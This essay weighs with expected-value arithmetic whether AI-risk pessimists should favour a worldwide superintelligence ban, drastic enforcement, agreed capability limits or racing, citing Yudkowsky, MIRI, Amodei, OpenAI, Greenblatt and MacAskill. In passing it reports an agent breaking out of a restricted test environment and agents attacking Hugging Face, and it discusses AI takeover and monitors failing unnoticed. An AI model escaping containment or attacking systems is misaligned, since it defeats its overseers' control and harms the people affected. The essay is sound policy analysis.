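A high p(doom) doesn't by itself favour any course of action, because the choice depends on how much each course would change the odds of a good outcome. Someone who gives a good outcome a 2% chance whatever people do has no reason, as far as AI risk goes, to prefer a ban on superintelligence to a race to build it. Someone who is just as pessimistic about a race but thinks a ban would raise the chance to 30% has a very good reason to prefer the ban.

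### When a ban is worth attempting

Trying for a ban is a gamble, since a failed attempt may leave things worse. It could use up goodwill that smaller measures needed, or slow down the most careful developers and nobody else. Let a be the chance of a good outcome if people don't try for a ban, b the chance if they achieve one, and c the chance if they try and fail. If the attempt has a probability p of succeeding, it is worth making when:

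p × b + (1 − p) × c > a

which is true whenever p is above (a − c) / (b − c).

| | No attempt (a) | Ban achieved (b) | Attempt fails (c) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist who trusts bans | 2% | 30% | 1% | 3% |
| Pessimist who doubts bans | 2% | 3% | 1% | 50% |
| Optimist | 80% | 90% | 70% | 50% |

For a pessimist who trusts a ban to prevent disaster, attempting one raises the chance of a good outcome by 28 percentage points if the attempt succeeds and lowers it by one if it fails, so the attempt is worth making even if it will probably fail. A pessimist who expects a ban only to postpone the same disaster needs the same odds of success as the optimist does to favor an attempt.

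The rule doesn't account for a ban that lasts only five years or binds only some countries. It also counts only the chance of a good outcome, so it leaves out people who would die during a ban because better medicine wasn't available. The value of a should be the chance of a good outcome under the best alternative, which may be better than doing nothing. If the same effort spent on safety research would raise that chance from 2% to 4%, the first pessimist needs a 10% chance of success instead of 3%.

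It also treats the attempt as a single decision, although a campaign for a ban already exists. If the campaign will go ahead anyway, a new supporter can't avoid the harm from a failed attempt by staying out. Each percentage point they add to the chance of success is then worth (b − c) / 100, which is 0.29 points to the pessimist who trusts bans and 0.2 to the optimist. These two disagree sharply about whether anyone should have started the campaign, but much less about whether to help it now, provided that extra help wouldn't make a failure more damaging.

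### What a worldwide ban would involve

Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for Time magazine, proposed the strictest version of a halt. He was responding to an open letter asking for a six-month pause, which he thought far too short. He wanted large training runs stopped worldwide and indefinitely, with no exception for governments or armies. Governments would shut down large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold and cap the computing power anyone could use for training. They would lower the cap over the years, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips.

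The best argument for a ban is that every country has the same interest in it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposal describes the danger as anyone, anywhere building superintelligence with present methods. If that is right, a government that cheats endangers its own citizens, so countries could keep the agreement out of self-interest, provided they believe the pessimists about the danger.

MIRI has since worked out the details. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and checks that members comply, while people keep using today's safe AI. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers possible wording. They present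 it as an illustration and say they are not experts in international law.

Checking compliance is the main practical difficulty. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares the treaty to past arms control agreements but concedes that benign AI work is hard to tell from dangerous work. Inspectors can find a building full of chips much more easily than a handful of people with a better algorithm. Lowering the cap on computing power over time compensates for better algorithms for a while, but it makes the ban more intrusive every year.

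### The risk of war

Yudkowsky's most controversial passage was about enforcement. He wanted governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement built a GPU cluster. He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

Suppose enforcing a ban brings a chance w of nuclear war and, to take the worst case, that such a war always destroys humanity's prospects. The chance of a good outcome is then (1 − w) × b, which is better than a if:

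w < 1 − a / b

For the pessimist, who thinks a ban would raise the odds of a good outcome from 2% to 30%, the limit is 93%. For the optimist, who thinks a ban would raise them from 80% to 90%, the limit is 11%. If the optimist thought a ban would raise the odds only to 81%, the limit would be about 1%.

One reader of the article reached a similar conclusion without the arithmetic, writing that the plan makes sense for someone with a p(doom) above 99% but is "absolutely insane" for someone below 20%. The claim about optimists is too strong as a general rule, since an optimist who expects a ban to help a lot can also accept a small risk of war. But the formula leaves out the people who would die in a war that humanity survived. Their deaths count more against the plan for an optimist, who thinks most of them would otherwise have lived, than for a thorough pessimist, who thinks AI would have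 killed most of them anyway.

Readers also disagreed about how likely war would be. One pointed out that Israel bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007, and that neither attack led to a full war. Another replied that both attacks were by a nuclear power on a country without nuclear weapons, so they are weak evidence about what would follow a strike on Chinese data centres. Others thought that if the major powers had already agreed on a ban, diplomacy and sanctions would probably be enough to stop smaller countries. The danger of war therefore depends mainly on whether China and the United States both join the agreement, which is why MIRI's later proposal puts them in charge of it.

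Two commenters worried about c. One expected the article to fail and its supporters to lose credibility with people who cared about safety but still wanted to use AI. The other feared that the public would stop listening if nothing terrible happened for a few years. A third commenter thought that extreme demands often win support for moderate groups, but admitted there was little evidence for this. If the third is right, c could be higher than a, and trying would be worthwhile at any odds.

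### Using a ban to make people smarter

A ban is worth little to a pessimist if nothing improves while it lasts. In 2023 Yudkowsky noted that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach the abilities it had then, and thought that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. That suggests a ban would need to last 30 years or more.

He and Soares would like to use some of that time to enhance human intelligence. They hope much cleverer researchers could tell real solutions to alignment from fake ones. An enhanced person would also start with human motives, which nobody knows how to guarantee in an AI.

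One objection to enhancing human intelligence is that it is slow. Children born with enhanced intelligence in 2035 would not begin research careers until the late 2050s, and safe methods of enhancing adults may never exist. Enhanced people might also be unsafe to rely on. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that efforts to make people smarter could also make them more unstable or power-seeking.

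Whether enhancement works could decide whether a ban is worth attempting. Suppose a ban has a 50% chance of lasting long enough to be useful. If it does, enhanced researchers give humanity a 58% chance of a good outcome, and if it doesn't, the chance stays at 2%:

0.5 × 58% + 0.5 × 2% = 30%

If ordinary researchers would lower the 58% to 10%, a ban would give only a 6% chance of a good outcome. The pessimist would then need a 20% chance of achieving the ban, up from 3%, to prefer pursuing it.

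### Staying ahead of authoritarian states

In January 2026 Amodei argued for nearly the opposite course. He expected authoritarian countries to ignore any halt, since nobody can meaningfully enforce one, and hoped to slow them down by denying them chips. China was several years behind the United States in producing the best chips in quantity, and he expected the critical period to fall within those years. Democracies could then use part of their lead to build AI more carefully, under common legal rules for their own companies.

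He admits that care and speed conflict, since a rival can catch up while a developer works on safety. The right balance depends on how much it matters who builds advanced AI first. The table gives invented figures for how an optimist and a pessimist would each compare careful development with hurrying.

| | Chance that democracies lead | Good outcome if they lead | Good outcome if a rival leads | Overall |
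|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist, careful | 50% | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| Optimist, hurried | 90% | 70% | 30% | 66% |
| Pessimist, careful | 50% | 4% | 1% | 2.5% |
| Pessimist, hurried | 90% | 2% | 1% | 1.9% |

Pessimism about control is a reason to reject the race argument, however frightening the rival is, because a country that builds a superintelligence it can't control gains almost nothing by being first. An optimist should hurry, because if control is likely, which country leads makes a difference of at least 40 points.

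The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes two further objections. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he complains that Amodei's essay deals only with modest gains in capability, as if progress would mostly stop once AI reached the level of a country of geniuses. If progress continues, a lead of a few years also has to be enough for aligning much stronger systems. The second objection concerns Anthropic's plan to set an example of good practice that it hopes other companies will copy. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and says it works best for the company in front. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company that races to superintelligence to lead on safety also encourages its rivals to race, and that even Anthropic's standard of safety is far too low.

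Amodei has moved somewhat towards the pessimists since January. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

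He also explained that he had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because the models of the time could barely act or deceive. Using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are worth studying, so a year of delay now would improve safety more than it would have then, which means that b in the rule for a ban has risen.

In November Amodei still called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He therefore disagrees with the pessimists partly about whether AI can be built safely. Someone who accepted his reasoning but put the chance of success at 2% would have to oppose building it, at least until the chance improved.

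### Agreed limits on capability

On the day Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week delay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a course between a race and a ban. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that AI should give people more power over their lives, which is a reason both to keep building it and to limit how far it surpasses them. They want AI companies to agree on such limits and to pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow.

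The appeal of shared limits is that no company would have to fall behind by being careful. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the company stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September, after an agent had broken out of a restricted test environment, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Under shared limits, its rivals would have had to stop too. Altman and Brockman, who lead OpenAI, also say they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it.

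But they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey, or what would happen to a company that didn't. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The suggested measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model can become much better at acting in the world without predicting text any better, so a limit on perplexity alone could be easy to get round.

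For a pessimist, nearly everything depends on where the first limit is set. If it is below the level at which an AI could defeat humanity, it effectively bans such AI for as long as it holds. If it is above that level, companies will go through the critical try before they reach the limit. Altman and Brockman sensibly suggest that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but monitoring might fail without anyone noticing.

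Suppose there is a 30% chance that companies agree on limits, a 40% chance that the first limit is low enough if they do, and a 50% chance that everyone then obeys it. The chance that the limits achieve what a ban would is then 6% (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5). That is twice what the pessimist who trusts bans needs, so this pessimist has reason to support the proposal while pressing for a low first limit. But a limit set too high could wrongly convince governments that they had dealt with the problem.

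### Plans for different amounts of political will

Few people can choose between a treaty and a race, because the answer depends on what governments and companies are willing to do. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, therefore sorts plans by how much political will they need:

- **Plan A** needs strong international cooperation and allows about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled increase in AI's abilities.
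- **Plan B** needs the US government to secure a lead of one to three years for safety work.
- **Plan C** needs only the leading company to care enough to spend its lead of two to nine months on misalignment, then hand work over to AI systems in a hurried and imperfect way.
- **Plan D** is for a company that hardly cares, where a small team does what it can with limited computing power.

A fifth plan, E, is for a world with less will than that.

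This approach gives people something useful to do even if governments don't listen. It also separates the work of raising political will from the work of making the best of whatever will there is. Suppose a pessimist gives a good outcome a 30% chance under plan A, 10% under B, 4% under C and 2% under D, and expects the world to stay at D. A campaign with a 2% chance of moving the world to A adds 0.56 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome (2% of the 28-point difference). A campaign with a 20% chance of moving it to C adds 0.4 points. Technical work that raises the chance of success under D from 2% to 3% adds a full point, provided someone knows how to do it.

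A pessimist's main objection is that the plans assume more time can make AI safer. Ten years is only a third of the time that Yudkowsky thought reasonable in 2023. Plan C also relies on handing work to AI systems within months, although the models in *TASTE* were poor judges of safety research. Someone who thinks a few months or years would barely change the odds should put most of their effort into achieving plan A or a longer ban. Someone who thinks the first year of careful work would remove most of the danger should be content with plan B, which is far easier to achieve.

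### Outcomes between extinction and success

The calculations so far give every failure a value of zero. Some failures are much worse than others, and some people would count a few of them as partial successes.

Placing a value on survival without control doesn't change the choice if every course leads to the same mix of failures. Suppose three quarters of failures leave survivors, as Greenblatt estimates for AI takeovers, and that survival without control is worth half as much as a good outcome. An average failure is then worth 0.375 of a good outcome. For the pessimist who trusts bans, the 2%, 30% and 1% become 38.8%, 56.3% and 38.1%, and a ban still needs a 3% chance of success to be the better choice.

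The choice can change when one course makes a particular kind of failure more likely, most clearly permanent rule by a few people. Amodei points out that dictators today need others to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. Obedient AI would remove that limit. A handful of people could command a drone army and use AI to read every message and identify the disloyal. Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, but also about democratic governments and AI companies, including by implication his own. The AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 also called for more work on the risk of human takeover.

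A permanent dictatorship that relies on AI requires AI that obeys. Someone who is sure that nobody can control a superintelligence should therefore worry less about this risk, because the would-be dictator would lose power along with everyone else. The risk is greatest if alignment turns out to be fairly easy, or if AI too weak to escape control is still strong enough to keep a government in power forever.

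Successful alignment research therefore makes both a good outcome and tyranny more likely. Suppose a project raises the chance of obedient AI, which leads to a good outcome 70% of the time and to permanent tyranny 30% of the time. If a good outcome is worth 100 and extinction 0, the project is worthwhile unless tyranny is worth less than about −233, because 0.7 × 100 ≈ 0.3 × 233. Few people would rate tyranny that low, but work that makes it less likely would still raise the value of the research.

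Futures with great suffering, which researchers call s-risks, could be even worse. They might involve enormous numbers of minds that can suffer, so even a small chance of such a future can outweigh everything else for someone who cares mostly about preventing suffering.

The next table compares two courses for someone who is worried about control but doesn't think it is hopeless. One is a secretive national project that would try to build obedient AI first. The other is a set of international limits that spreads power more widely but is more likely to collapse and leave a careless developer in the lead. The chances are invented, and the last three columns show how three people might value each outcome.

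| Outcome | National project | International limits | Any survival has value | Tyranny is worse than extinction | Suffering matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 25% | 20% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Permanent rule by a few | 30% | 10% | 30 | −50 | 30 |
| Survival without control | 10% | 10% | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Extinction | 33% | 59.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Great suffering | 2% | 0.5% | −100 | −100 | −1,000 |
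| **Expected value of the project** | | | **35** | **11** | **17** |
| **Expected value of the limits** | | | **25.5** | **17.5** | **21** |

The national project has a better chance of a good outcome and a much lower chance of extinction. Someone who places some value on any outcome in which humanity survives should choose it. Someone who thinks tyranny is worse than extinction, or who gives great suffering ten times as much weight, should choose the limits, even if they agree with the first person about every probability. Comparing the two courses by p(doom) alone would hide this difference in values.

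### Making a surviving future better

Some people doubt that survival should be the main goal. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill treats the value of the future as the product of two factors: the chance that humanity avoids catastrophe (S) and how good the future is if it does, as a share of the best we could feasibly achieve (F). He thinks S is above 80% and F is below 10%. If S is 80% and F is 10%, removing all risk of catastrophe would gain 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as feasible would gain 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

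For a pessimist, the same model can favor reducing the risk over improving the future. If the chance of survival (S) is 5% and a surviving future would achieve 10% of its potential value (F), removing the risk would gain 9.5% of that potential and perfecting the future only 4.5%. Perfecting the future would gain more only if S were greater than F. So MacAskill's argument that survival has been overrated depends on rejecting near-zero odds of survival, or on thinking that F is even lower.

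MacAskill adds that a world which only just escapes extinction is probably badly run, so saving it may be worth less than it seems. This applies especially to drastic measures, because a future secured through war or secret police may not be worth much more than the one people feared. But he concedes that nobody knows how easy it is to improve the long-term future, so he claims only that doing so is roughly as important as preventing extinction. Preventing a small group from seizing power, for example, would serve both aims and be worthwhile on most of the views in the table.

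### When pessimism justifies a drastic course

Even someone who gives a good outcome only a 2% chance could lose that chance by taking a drastic course. Pessimism therefore justifies such a course only if it would work much better than the alternatives and its chance of success is high enough to make up for the harm if it fails.

The pessimist also has to allow for being wrong. Suppose someone isn't sure whether to accept the optimist's figures or those of the pessimist who trusts bans, and thinks a ban is equally achievable either way. They can find the chance of success they need by averaging each of a, b and c across the two sets of figures.

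| Confidence in the pessimist's figures | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3% |
| 90% | 7% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 10% | 44% |

If the pessimist allows a 10% chance that the optimist is right, the requirement doubles, because a failed attempt loses ten points if the optimist is right and only one if the pessimist is. A campaign that would do little harm even if the optimist is right is therefore much easier to justify than one that might start a war in that case.

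By this standard, arguing publicly for a treaty is reasonable for most pessimists who think a ban would help. Advocates ask governments to act openly, and they can stop if the evidence changes. Some agreement is also more likely now that the United States and China have a hotline for reporting AI incidents. An airstrike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country that has rejected the treaty is much harder to defend. It would make sense only to someone almost certain that the data centre would lead to catastrophe and that bombing it would prevent one.

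A commenter on Yudkowsky's article argued that if everyone whose estimates were far from those of other experts took extreme action on their own judgement, there would be many extreme actions that most experts thought harmful. But Yudkowsky was asking governments to act, and governments hear from other experts too. A pessimist can consistently argue in public for a drastic policy and still refuse to take drastic action alone.
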